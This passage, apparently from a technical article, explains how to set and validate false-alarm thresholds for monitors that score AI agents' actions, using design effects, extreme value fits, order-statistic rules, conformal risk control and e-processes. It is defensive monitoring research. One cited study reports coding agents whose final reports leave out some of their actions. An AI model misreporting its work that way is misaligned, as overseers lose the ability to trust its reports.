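The intraclass correlation is also the share of the total variance that lies between trajectories. If the variance between trajectories is 10 and the variance within them is 90, ρ is 10/100 = 0.1. The between-trajectory part isn't directly visible. Trajectory averages would differ somewhat even if all trajectories were alike, because each is an average of a limited number of varying scores. With 40 actions per trajectory, the variance of the averages is 10 + 90/40 = 12.25. The usual estimate removes the excess. If V is the variance of the trajectory averages and W is the pooled variance within trajectories, it is

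(V − W/n) / (V − W/n + W).

Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.12 instead of 0.1 with 40 actions per trajectory, and 0.38 with only two. Mustahsan and colleagues use the plain variance of question averages, which probably helps explain why one of their estimates fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64, where the omission hardly matters.

A team that only wants the design effect at its current trajectory length can calculate it without estimating ρ, by multiplying V by n and dividing by the total variance. Here that gives 12.25 × 40/100 = 4.9. This also works for fading correlation, since V reflects every covariance within a trajectory.

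The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of clusters. For roughly normal scores and k trajectories of equal length, the standard error of the estimated ρ is approximately

(1 − ρ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] × √(2 / [n(n − 1)(k − 1)]).

With 500 trajectories of 40 actions and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of the estimate of ρ is 0.007. The 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.086 to 0.114, which gives an effective sample size between 3,700 and 4,600. With 20 trajectories, the standard error is 0.036 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the effective sample size of those 800 actions could be anywhere from about 100 to 375.

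*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory store that an agent writes for itself, estimates an intraclass correlation of 0.077 from ten runs on each of 36 facts, which gives a design effect of 1.69. By the formula above, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.04, so the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for the design effect runs from just under 1 to about 2.4. The study bases its conclusions on a cluster bootstrap and uses the design effect as a rule of thumb for planning. A comparison that would need 97 independent runs per group needs 164 correlated ones. Since only about 12% of runs fall into the rarer group, that means roughly 1,400 runs in total, on 141 facts.

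### Measured values

Published intraclass correlations for AI systems mostly concern repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. The correlation in success between trials of the same GAIA question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. They consider a high correlation desirable because it means that the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeating a question adds little evidence.

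*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. In a pilot, one agent attempted 40 tasks 30 times each, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.48 between trials of the same task. The 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.60 by the normal approximation. At a correlation of 0.48, the pilot's 1,200 trials were worth about 80 independent ones, and repeating the same 40 tasks more times could not have raised that above 83.

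*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines a broader cluster, the software repository, using 5,851 sessions of coding agents in 205 repositories. The correlation between sessions in the same repository was 0.155 for how far the agent departed from its plan and 0.082 for the share of its actions that its final report left out. These correlations are low, but the clusters are large. The second measure covers 5,115 sessions, about 25 per repository. If the sessions were spread evenly across repositories, the design effect would be 3.0 and they would be worth about 1,730 independent sessions. An uneven spread would make them worth less.

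The scoring model can also introduce correlation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer matched a reference, ten times per item under each of three prompts. On a balanced set of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the number of equivalent independent judgments only from 1.116 to 1.123. When Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model that assumed independent judgments, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the rate found from human labels in all 42 settings, because the intervals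 were too narrow and the estimates were biased. A monitoring team that scores the same benign actions ten times therefore doesn't get a calibration set ten times as large.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and reduces the 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. The table lists these results, and its last column is calculated from the correlations.

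| Source | Level of the correlation | Intraclass correlation | What a cluster is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Trials of one question | 0.304–0.774 | 64 trials: 1.3–3.2 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Trials of one question | 0.496–0.735 | 64 trials: 1.4–2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Trials of one task | 0.48 | 30 trials: 2.0 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Sessions in one repository | 0.082–0.155 | 25 sessions: 5.3–8.4 |
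| Zhang and Martinez | Judgments of one item | 0.50–0.93 | 10 judgments: 1.07–1.81 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Answers to one prompt | 0.258 | 20 answers: 3.4 |
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | Runs on one fact | 0.077 | 10 runs: 5.9 |

None of these values is for actions within a trajectory, and searches found no published values that are. The 0.1 in the running example is therefore an assumption, and a team has to measure the correlation in its own records.

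The design effect depends on whether clustering is measured within groups or across the pooled data. *Who Gets Named* compared prompts in two languages and got a design effect of 3.83 within each language but 5.35 when it pooled them, because pooling counted the difference between the languages as variation between prompts. For a calibration set, the right choice depends on how the trajectories are sampled. If a team always takes 250 coding and 250 email trajectories, the difference between coding and email isn't sampling error and doesn't belong in the design effect. The difference does belong there if the team draws 500 trajectories at random from mixed traffic, because the mix then varies from one draw to the next.

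### Each statistic has its own design effect

Two statistics computed from the same records can have very different design effects. In the running example, exactly one action in 40 is the last of its trajectory. Any other 500 trajectories of 40 actions would give the same share, so its variance and design effect are both zero. The share of actions that belong to coding tasks has a design effect of 40, because it varies only between whole trajectories. Neither value helps to predict the design effect of the average score or of the share of flagged actions.

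Measured values vary in the same way. The pilot by Li and colleagues reports how closely two halves of the trials agree on each measure, which can be converted into correlations between single trials. For the safety tasks, these correlations are about 0.35 for whether the agent did something unsafe and 0.47 for whether it finished the task safely. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) analyses people's responses in repeated trials of a psychological test. As a precaution, it uses the largest design effect among its variables, and it estimates that 50 sessions may hold only about 245 independent trials.

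Clustering can even make a comparison more precise. If a team runs two monitors on the same 500 trajectories and studies the difference between their scores, any task effect that raises both scores equally cancels out. Applying the design effect of either monitor's average score would then overstate the uncertainty in the difference. *Who Gets Named* compares four models that all answered the same prompts, and it avoids this mistake by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt while keeping the model labels fixed.

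Correlations for task success and for a monitor's average score are therefore poor guides to the correlation between the monitor's flags. The autoregressive series with coefficient 0.8 and normal noise has a design effect of 8 for the average of 40 values, but its extremes stop clustering as the threshold rises.

Even a design effect measured on the flags themselves would describe only the variance. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial confidence interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends modeling the clustering directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own rate. Fitting such a model still requires estimating the correlation from the data, but in the running example all 20 flags come from five trajectories.

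## Why does a very low false-positive rate leave fewer still?

The average score uses all 20,000 actions, but the threshold depends only on the highest few. For a target of 0.1%, the plain method sets the threshold at the 21st highest score, which leaves 20 actions above it. A target of 5% would leave 1,000. Clustering makes those 20 actions equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the size of this reduction can differ greatly from the design effect of the average score.

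### The variance of a threshold

Let q be the score that exactly a share p of benign actions exceed, with p = 0.001 here. The team doesn't know q, so it uses the corresponding score in its own records. Suppose 26 of the recorded actions happen to score above q instead of the expected 20. To flag only 20, the plain method must set the threshold above q, and the distance depends on how thinly the scores are spread there. If f(q) is the density of the scores at q, meaning the share of actions per point of score, then

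estimated threshold − q ≈ (share of recorded actions above q − p) / f(q).

Bahadur proved this for independent observations. *Normal Limits, Nonnormal Limits, and the Bootstrap for Quantiles of Dependent Data* (Sharipov and Wendler, 2012) proves it for long records in which the dependence between observations fades fast enough with the distance between them. Independent trajectories of 40 actions easily meet that requirement, because actions 40 or more places apart in the joined record belong to different trajectories.

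For N independent actions, the share above q has variance p(1 − p)/N. Clustering multiplies this by D, the design effect of the indicator "this action exceeds the threshold". The variance of the estimated threshold is therefore approximately

D · p(1 − p) / (N · f(q)²).

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (Doss, Flegal and colleagues, 2012) derives an equivalent formula for the output of computer simulations in which each value depends on the one before. It estimates the numerator by splitting the output into batches and measuring how much the share of exceedances varies between them. Using trajectories as the batches gives D = 3.97 in the running example.

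Suppose that near q the share of actions above a given score falls tenfold for every ten-point increase in the score. Then f(q) is 0.00023 per point, and the standard error of the threshold is 1.0 point if actions are independent and 1.9 points if D is 4. With the same tail and independent actions, a threshold for a 5% target would have a standard error of 0.13 points.

The formula fails if almost no scores lie near q. For example, benign scores might cluster below 30 and around 80, with a gap between. Sharipov and Wendler cover the case in which the density falls to zero at q. If the share of actions above a score changes only with the square of the score's distance from q, the error shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as many actions. The error also stops following a normal distribution. Whole-number scores have no density, so the formula is only a rough guide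 for monitors that use them.

### Why flags and scores have different correlations

Let c be the chance that the monitor flags one action, given that it flags another in the same trajectory. It then flags both with probability pc, so the covariance of the two indicators is pc − p². Dividing by their variance, p(1 − p), gives the correlation

(c − p) / (1 − p).

When flags are rare, the correlation is almost equal to c. In the running example, three of the other 39 actions in a flagged action's trajectory are also flagged, so c is 3/39, or 7.7%, and the correlation is 0.076. The design effect is then 1 + 39 × 0.076 = 3.96.

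This calculation doesn't use the correlation of the scores, which can be much higher or lower than c. Davis and Mikosch (2009) faced this problem in *The extremogram* when choosing between two models of financial returns. In one, a large return makes the next returns more variable. In the other, a separate process sets the variability, and a fresh random draw produces each extreme return. The two models can have nearly the same tails and the same autocorrelation of squared returns, yet extremes cluster only in the first. Davis and Mikosch therefore propose measuring the equivalent of c at each time lag, for increasingly rare events.

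### Two kinds of tail

The limit of c as the threshold rises is called the tail dependence coefficient. If the scores follow a Gaussian (normal) dependence model with any correlation below 1, this coefficient is zero. For example, suppose two standard normal scores have a correlation of 0.5. When one is 3, the other averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it must be 1.7 standard deviations above that average to reach 3 as well. When one is 6, the other must be 3.5 standard deviations above its average to reach 6. As the threshold rises, the share of exceedances that are joint therefore shrinks toward zero.

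A Student-t model behaves differently. One way to produce it is to draw normal scores for a whole trajectory and then divide them all by the same random number. If that number is small, it stretches all the scores away from the average, and several can become extreme together. A very high score is therefore a sign that the divisor was small, and raising the threshold doesn't remove this effect. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient as

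2 T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]),

where ρ is the correlation, ν is the number of degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails) and T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.1 the coefficient is 0.099. With ρ = 0 it is still 0.076, so scores with no correlation at all would have a design effect of 1 for their average and about 3.9 for very rare flags. As *Investigating Extreme Dependences* puts it, no general relation exists between tail dependence and linear correlation.

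The table gives design effects calculated from these models for trajectories of 40 actions, with the same correlation between every pair of scores.

| Model of the scores | Average score | Flags at 5% | Flags at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, correlation 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The first and third models can't be told apart by the correlation of their scores, but at a 0.1% target, 20,000 actions are equivalent to about 18,700 independent ones under the first and about 3,900 under the third. In the second row, Gaussian flags still cluster noticeably at 0.1% because the correlation is high.

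Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, find that tail dependence in both families is generally larger at finite levels than in the limit. They also study correlations that vary at random. This may suit agents better, because scores are probably more correlated in a trajectory with a retry loop than in one without. Random variation makes tail dependence much larger than in an ordinary model with the same overall correlation. Suppose scores have a Gaussian correlation of 0.5 in a fifth of the trajectories and none in the rest, for an average of 0.1. The design effect for flags at 0.1% is then 1.4, compared with 1.07 if the correlation is 0.1 in every trajectory.

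A shared cause makes flags cluster at high thresholds only if it can produce very high scores. If all the scores in a trajectory shift by the same normally distributed amount, and the remaining variation is also normal, the scores again follow the Gaussian model. The agent that waited for a build is the opposite case, because all its actions scored 71, so c is 1 at any threshold between the ordinary score of 12 and 71.

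Rare causes of this kind can make a 5% threshold look safer than it is. Suppose one trajectory in 100 contains four actions that score extremely high, and the other actions above the 5% threshold are scattered at random. At 5%, the scattered flags outnumber the clustered ones by about 49 to 1, and the design effect is 1.06. At 0.1%, only the clustered flags remain, and the design effect is 3.96. A design effect measured at 5% can therefore be too high for a 0.1% threshold, as with Gaussian scores, or too low, as in this example.

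Clustering also varies with the threshold in real measurements. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) finds that the extremal index of storm surges changes substantially across a range of levels. A monitoring team can check how c changes by calculating it at 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, although the estimates become noisier as the number of flags falls. As with m, the team needs the value at its own threshold, and *Estimating Extremal Dependence in Univariate and Multivariate Time Series via the Extremogram* (2011) likewise treats replacing such a probability with its limit as unnecessary.

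### Flags as clusters that arrive at random

When flagged trajectories are rare and independent of one another, their number is approximately Poisson, so its variance is about equal to its mean. Each flagged trajectory contributes a random number of flags, C, so the total number of flags follows a compound Poisson distribution. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (Robert, 2008) describes the same result for a long series: if distant parts of the series are nearly independent, exceedances of a high level can only have a compound Poisson limit.

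Let μ be the expected number of flagged trajectories. The expected number of flags is μE[C]. Its variance has two parts: μ × Var(C), because trajectories contribute different numbers of flags, and μ × E[C]², because the number of flagged trajectories varies. Together they make μE[C²]. Independent flags with the same expected total would have a variance of about μE[C], so

D ≈ E[C²] / E[C].

If every flagged trajectory has exactly four flags, D is 16/4 = 4. If the sizes follow a geometric distribution with mean 4, as they would if each flag had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, then Var(C) is 12, E[C²] is 28 and D is 7. The 20 flags are equivalent to five independent ones in the first case and about three in the second.

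The ratio E[C²]/E[C] is also the average number of flags in the trajectory that a randomly chosen flag belongs to. A randomly chosen flag is more likely to come from a trajectory with many flags, just as a passenger who arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap between buses than in a short one. Janßen and Segers (2022), in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*, distinguish this "inspected" cluster size from the typical one and point out that only the typical size is the inverse of the extremal index. The index, which is 0.25 in both cases above, is therefore enough to convert between per-action and per-trajectory rates but not to calculate the uncertainty.

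One retry loop can largely determine D. If four flagged trajectories have one flag each and a fifth has 16, the mean is still four, but D is 260/20 = 13, so the 20 flags carry about as much information as one and a half independent flags. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) proves that any distribution of cluster sizes can occur in the limit, so theory can't rule this one out. The team has to estimate the sizes from its own records, and five flagged trajectories give little evidence of how often a loop with 16 flags occurs.

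The uncertainty is both large and asymmetric. If the true rate is 1% of trajectories, about one in eight sets of 500 trajectories will contain two or fewer flagged trajectories, and so at most eight flags when each has four. If flags were independent at the same per-action rate, only about one set in 500 would contain so few flags. Five flagged trajectories are compatible with an expected number between 1.6 and 11.7, at 95% confidence. For a threshold fixed in advance and clusters of exactly four flags, the true per-action rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%, compared with 0.06% to 0.15% if the 20 flags were independent.

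The relative standard error of the per-action rate is approximately √(D/Np), so it falls slowly as the team adds records. It is 45% for D = 4 and 59% for D = 7. To reduce it to 10%, the team would need 10,000 trajectories of 40 actions if D = 4 and 17,500 if D = 7.

### Extrapolating the tail

A team that can't collect that many trajectories could use the scores just below the threshold to estimate where the highest scores should lie. Statisticians often do this for rare floods and storms. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) tests such methods at the 99.9th percentile, the level in the running example, on the grounds that direct estimates there are infeasible or too noisy to be useful.

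The peaks-over-threshold method starts from a lower score v that many observations exceed. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough v approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a share ζ of observations exceeds v, the share above a higher score x is then

ζ × [1 + ξ(x − v)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far the excesses spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. The tail is exponential when ξ = 0 and heavier when ξ is positive. When ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit.

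The formula describes single excesses, and the usual ways of fitting it treat them as independent. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which uses extreme value theory to place a classifier's threshold beyond the highest observed score, assumes that scores are independent. Agent records need declustering first, which means keeping only the highest score from each cluster, and here each trajectory is a cluster. In a continuous record, the analyst would have to choose the gap that separates clusters, as for the runs estimator. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety* (2023) points out that too long a gap leaves too few peaks for the fit.

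Suppose 100 of the 500 trajectories peak above 60, by five points on average, and the team wants the score that 1% of trajectories exceed. With an exponential tail, this is 60 + 5 × ln(20), or 75.0. Reading the threshold directly off the sorted peaks would rely on about five trajectories and have a standard error of 2.2 points. The fit uses all 100 peaks, which modestly reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points, even if the team also has to estimate ξ. At a target of 0.1%, the team would expect an average of only 0.5 flagged trajectories in its records, so only the fit can give a usable threshold, with a standard error of about 5.1 points.

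In return, the team must assume that one smooth curve describes both the scores above 60 and the much rarer ones above the final threshold. That assumption would be false if scores in the sixties came from ordinary file edits and scores in the eighties came from tasks that need administrator commands. The team would have few records from which to detect the error, because scores in the eighties are scarce.

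The shape matters more the further the team extrapolates. The table keeps the average excess at five points and changes only ξ.

| Shape ξ | Score that 1% of trajectories exceed | Score that 0.1% of trajectories exceed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| 0 | 75.0 | 86.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 97.7 |

With 100 peaks, the estimated ξ would have a standard error of about 0.1, so all three shapes could be compatible with the same records. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) calls the resulting confidence intervals "alarmingly wide". *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) fixes ξ at zero for its climate data to stabilise the extrapolation, but this replaces the uncertainty with a further assumption. If a monitor can't score above 100, its team can at least rule out a positive ξ at the extreme end of the tail.

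Declustering also changes what the fitted curve describes. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) notes that declustering removes exceedances, so the analyst has to re-estimate the share above v from the declustered data. Here that share, ζ, is 20% of trajectories, whatever the share of actions above 60. To reach a target of flagging 0.1% of actions, the team must also know how many flags a flagged trajectory will have on average at the final threshold, which the extrapolation doesn't show. If the average is four, the target corresponds to 1% of trajectories and a threshold of 75.0. If clusters break up at high scores and each flagged trajectory has only one flag, the target corresponds to 4% of trajectories and a threshold of 68.0.

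Fitted thresholds have a mixed record at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set them for an anomaly detector on several standard data sets and measured false alarms on held-out data. On the four lower-dimensional sets, the measured rates were 0.96% to 1.14% for a 1% target, but 0.01% to 0.16% for a 0.1% target. On the highest-dimensional sets the rates were above target, which the paper attributes to a poor model of normal data. None of the data sets contains agent trajectories, so the results don't test whether declustering would work on agent trajectories.

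For evaluations of language models, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends choosing checks before looking at the data, including how well the curve fits and whether the result is stable as v changes. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a monitor threshold from such a fit as an operating point without a certified false-alarm rate, and calls for validation that uses held-out data and accounts for dependence. That validation would face the same shortage of flagged trajectories, because another 500 benign trajectories would include only about five with a flag.

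## Can the threshold be set on whole trajectories?

A team can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting the share of benign trajectories that the monitor flags, rather than the share of actions. Each trajectory then counts as one observation, so the team does not need to estimate how its flags cluster.

### One number per trajectory

The monitor flags at least one action in a trajectory exactly when the highest score in that trajectory exceeds the threshold. For a trajectory of T actions with scores S₁ to S_T,

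P(some Sₜ > u) = P(max Sₜ > u).

The threshold that flags 1% of benign trajectories is therefore the 99th percentile of their highest scores. This is true however strongly the scores within a trajectory are correlated, and even if trajectories differ in length. In the running example, the team replaces its 20,000 scores with 500 maxima, one per trajectory. The trajectory in which the agent ran one command 40 times contributes a single score of 71, and a trajectory with 16 flags from a retry loop counts the same as a trajectory with one flag.

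*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also reduces each trajectory to a single score, for a two-armed robot. It smooths the scores over a window of 50 readings and keeps the highest smoothed value.

*Quantile Estimation in Dependent Sequences* (Heidelberger and Lewis, 1984) also uses maxima of dependent data, but to estimate an extreme percentile of the single values in a strongly correlated series. The usual estimate of that percentile needs an unmanageable amount of data. If a single value is below x with probability F(x), the highest of v independent values is below x with probability F(x)^v. The 99.9th percentile of single values is therefore about the median of the highest of 693, and a median is much easier to estimate. This conversion from maxima back to single values requires the values in each group to be nearly independent. A team that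 wants the per-trajectory rate doesn't need the conversion, so the values within a trajectory don't have to be nearly independent.

The team could instead set a separate threshold for each step and divide the limit on the flag rate among them. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this method with calibration on maxima, for image generators that reproduce their training data. Over 40 steps, a limit of 1% leaves 0.025% for each step. Even a guarantee that holds only on average would then need at least 3,999 trajectories, compared with 99 for a 1% limit on maxima. When flags cluster, dividing the limit also flags far fewer trajectories than the limit permits, because it adds the steps' probabilities as if no trajectory ever had two flags.

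If scores tend to rise as the record grows, the late steps determine any threshold shared by all steps, and suspicious early actions seldom reach it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which predicts robot failures, uses a threshold that varies with the step. The average score at each step sets the threshold's shape, and each calibration trajectory's largest deviation from that average, scaled by the usual spread, helps set its height. Each trajectory still gives one number, so dependence between steps doesn't matter. However, the team has to estimate the averages on separate trajectories, which leaves fewer for setting the height.

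### The order-statistic rule

The plain method would choose the threshold that five of the 500 maxima exceed. That is 1% of the records, but the true rate at a threshold chosen this way is above 1% more often than not. Sadhuka and colleagues allow for this error in e-valuator, their method for turning step scores into alarms. Their algorithm takes n benign trajectories, a target rate α and a permitted probability δ of missing the target:

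1. If (1 − α)^n is greater than δ, there are too few trajectories. The algorithm returns an infinite threshold, and the monitor never flags anything.
2. Otherwise, record the highest score in each trajectory and sort the n maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Find the smallest rank k such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability δ or less.
4. Use the k-th lowest maximum as the threshold.

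Let q be the true 99th percentile of the maxima. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q, which requires that at most n − k of the recorded maxima reach q. Each trajectory's maximum reaches q with probability 1%, so the number that do so among 500 is binomial with a mean of five. The probability that none do is 0.7%, that at most one does is 4.0%, and that at most two do is 12.3%.

With δ = 5%, the team can therefore leave at most one trajectory above the threshold, so k is 499 and the threshold is the second-highest maximum. In the running example, the threshold that flagged 20 actions had five trajectories above it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the team would have to raise that threshold until only one of the five remained above it.

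### How many trajectories the rule needs

The first step of the algorithm gives the minimum size of the calibration set. If no recorded trajectory exceeds the threshold, the probability of missing the target is (1 − α)^n, so the team needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, a team needs at least 299 trajectories for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, so recording longer trajectories doesn't reduce how many are needed. With 500 trajectories, the lowest per-trajectory rate a team can guarantee at this confidence is 0.6%.

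With the minimum number of trajectories, the threshold is the highest benign maximum in the records. The team needs 473 trajectories to leave one above the threshold and 628 to leave two. The rule becomes less cautious as the number of trajectories grows. With 5,000 trajectories and a 1% target, it leaves 38 above the threshold, not far below the plain method's 50.

A threshold based on the top two of 500 trajectories also depends heavily on whether those two are labelled correctly. If two harmful trajectories were mislabelled as benign and had the highest scores, the lower of their scores would become the threshold. The limit on false positives would still hold, but the monitor would miss much of the behaviour it was meant to catch.

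### A guarantee on average or with high confidence

Conformal risk control is less strict. It picks a threshold so that the expected loss on a new exchangeable unit stays below a target. Here the unit is a benign trajectory, and the loss is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if not. In the version that Schirmer and colleagues use, the threshold is the most sensitive one for which

(number of flagged calibration trajectories + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

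With 500 trajectories and a 1% target, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum, leaving four above it. If a new benign trajectory is exchangeable with the 500, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has probability 5/501, or just under 1%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which applies the same rule to robots, notes that the resulting rate is below the target by less than 1/(n + 1).

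That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team has only one, and the true rate for its threshold may be higher or lower than this average. The table compares the three rules for 500 independent trajectories and a 1% target. Its last column uses the exponential tail from the earlier extrapolation example.

| Rule | Trajectories left above the threshold | True rate, on average | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Threshold, on average |
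|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 5 | 1.2% | 62% | 74.5 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 1.0% | 44% | 75.5 |
| Order-statistic rule, 95% confidence | 1 | 0.4% | 4% | 80.9 |

If many teams used conformal risk control, their false-positive rates would average 1%, but 44% of the teams would have a rate above 1%. With the order-statistic rule, only 4% would. However, the order-statistic rule sets the threshold more than five points higher, so the monitor misses any harmful trajectory whose highest score falls between the two thresholds.

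Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-confidence rule for cases where a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration samples. A false positive usually takes some review time, and a team that finds 1.3% of benign trajectories flagged instead of 1% can adjust the threshold later. The average guarantee may therefore be enough when people audit the flags. It is less suitable when a flag automatically ends an agent's run, or when the team has promised a customer a maximum rate.

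The choice of bound also matters when so few trajectories are above the threshold. For their own high-confidence rule, Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. When the loss is always 0 or 1, this bound is looser than the exact binomial calculation. With 500 trajectories, a 1% target and 95% confidence, it allows no trajectories above the threshold.

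A high-confidence guarantee can be turned into an average one, but at low targets this takes more trajectories than conformal risk control. If the true rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, the average rate is at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues assign 90% of the overall target to α and 10% to δ in their experiments. For an overall target of 1%, α is then 0.9% and δ is 0.1%, which requires at least 765 trajectories, while conformal risk control needs only 99.

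### Thresholds on accumulated evidence

The team can take the maximum of a score other than the monitor's own. A trajectory with ten moderately suspicious actions may deserve more attention than one with a single alarming action, but the highest raw score doesn't reflect this. E-valuator therefore combines the monitor's scores so far into a running measure of evidence and sets the threshold on that measure.

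The theory behind this uses e-processes. An e-process is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 on benign trajectories, whatever rule decides when to stop watching. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the trajectory is not benign. If the trajectory is benign, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. If this happened with a probability above 1%, expected wealth would be more than one dollar, which is impossible. Ville's inequality states the general result:

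P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A threshold of 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of benign trajectories, regardless of how long they are or how strongly their actions depend on each other. In principle, setting it requires no calibration records.

But the team needs an actual e-process, and that requires knowing how scores behave. The one that Sadhuka and colleagues use is the density ratio

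Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₁ is the joint density of the scores on successful trajectories and p₀ the joint density on unsuccessful ones. Because these are joint densities, they include all the dependence between steps. If both are known exactly, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm on unsuccessful trajectories, so evidence against them accumulates as fast as possible on that scale.

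In practice nobody knows the two densities, and a poor estimate can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose an administrator command is twice as likely to appear in harmful trajectories as in benign ones, and an agent that uses it once always repeats it. The first use makes the ratio 2, and the correct ratio stays there because the repeats are certain in either case and add no evidence. An estimate that treated the actions as independent would double with each repeat and reach 128 after seven uses, so a harmless retry loop would cross the threshold of 100.

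E-valuator avoids this error by training a separate classifier for each step, which estimates the probability of success from all the scores so far. It then computes the density ratio from that probability and the overall share of successes. Because the estimates still contain errors, e-valuator treats the estimated ratio as one more score, records its maximum on each successful calibration trajectory, and applies the order-statistic rule instead of relying on Ville's inequality. Errors in the ratio then make the monitor less able to detect failures, but they don't affect the limit on false alarms.

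This requires more data. Sadhuka and colleagues use half of their calibration set to learn the ratio and the other half to set the threshold. A team with 500 benign trajectories would have 250 left for the threshold, fewer than the 299 it needs for a 1% target at 95% confidence. It would also need labelled examples of the behaviour it wants to detect, which are harder to find for harmful actions than for wrong answers. As future work, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest assuming that scores are independent and identically distributed across steps, which would make exact e-processes possible. That assumption would bring back the error in the example for agents that retry commands.

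### Tests on agents and language models

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-calling agents and a language model that reasons step by step. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of each dataset. E-valuator kept false alarms below the target on every dataset. No other method that did so had higher power, which is the share of unsuccessful trajectories flagged.

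The table gives results at a target of 0.4 for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The raw score here is a probability of success, so the monitor raises an alarm when it is low. "Randomized Ville" uses a threshold of 1/α on the estimated ratio and lowers it by a random amount at the last step.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
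| Randomized Ville | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Order-statistic rule on the raw score | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Randomized Ville also exceeded its false-alarm limit on three of the other five datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. The rules in the last two rows both stayed within the limit, but their false-alarm rates differed, so the two scores can't be compared directly. The rule on the raw score had a false-alarm rate less than a third of the limit, and a lower threshold would have raised its power. Tied scores are one likely reason for the low rate, since the language model that scored these trajectories wrote its probabilities as text and may have repeated a few round numbers.

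Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage for accumulated evidence. On mathematics problems, a single raw-score threshold with a high-confidence guarantee had about the same power as e-valuator. On two sets of harmful text, e-valuator detected more in one and the single threshold detected more in the other. The single threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution in the mathematics test. This delay is averaged only over detected cases, so a method that also catches difficult cases late can look slower. A version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its limit at targets of 5% and 10% on one of the two models.

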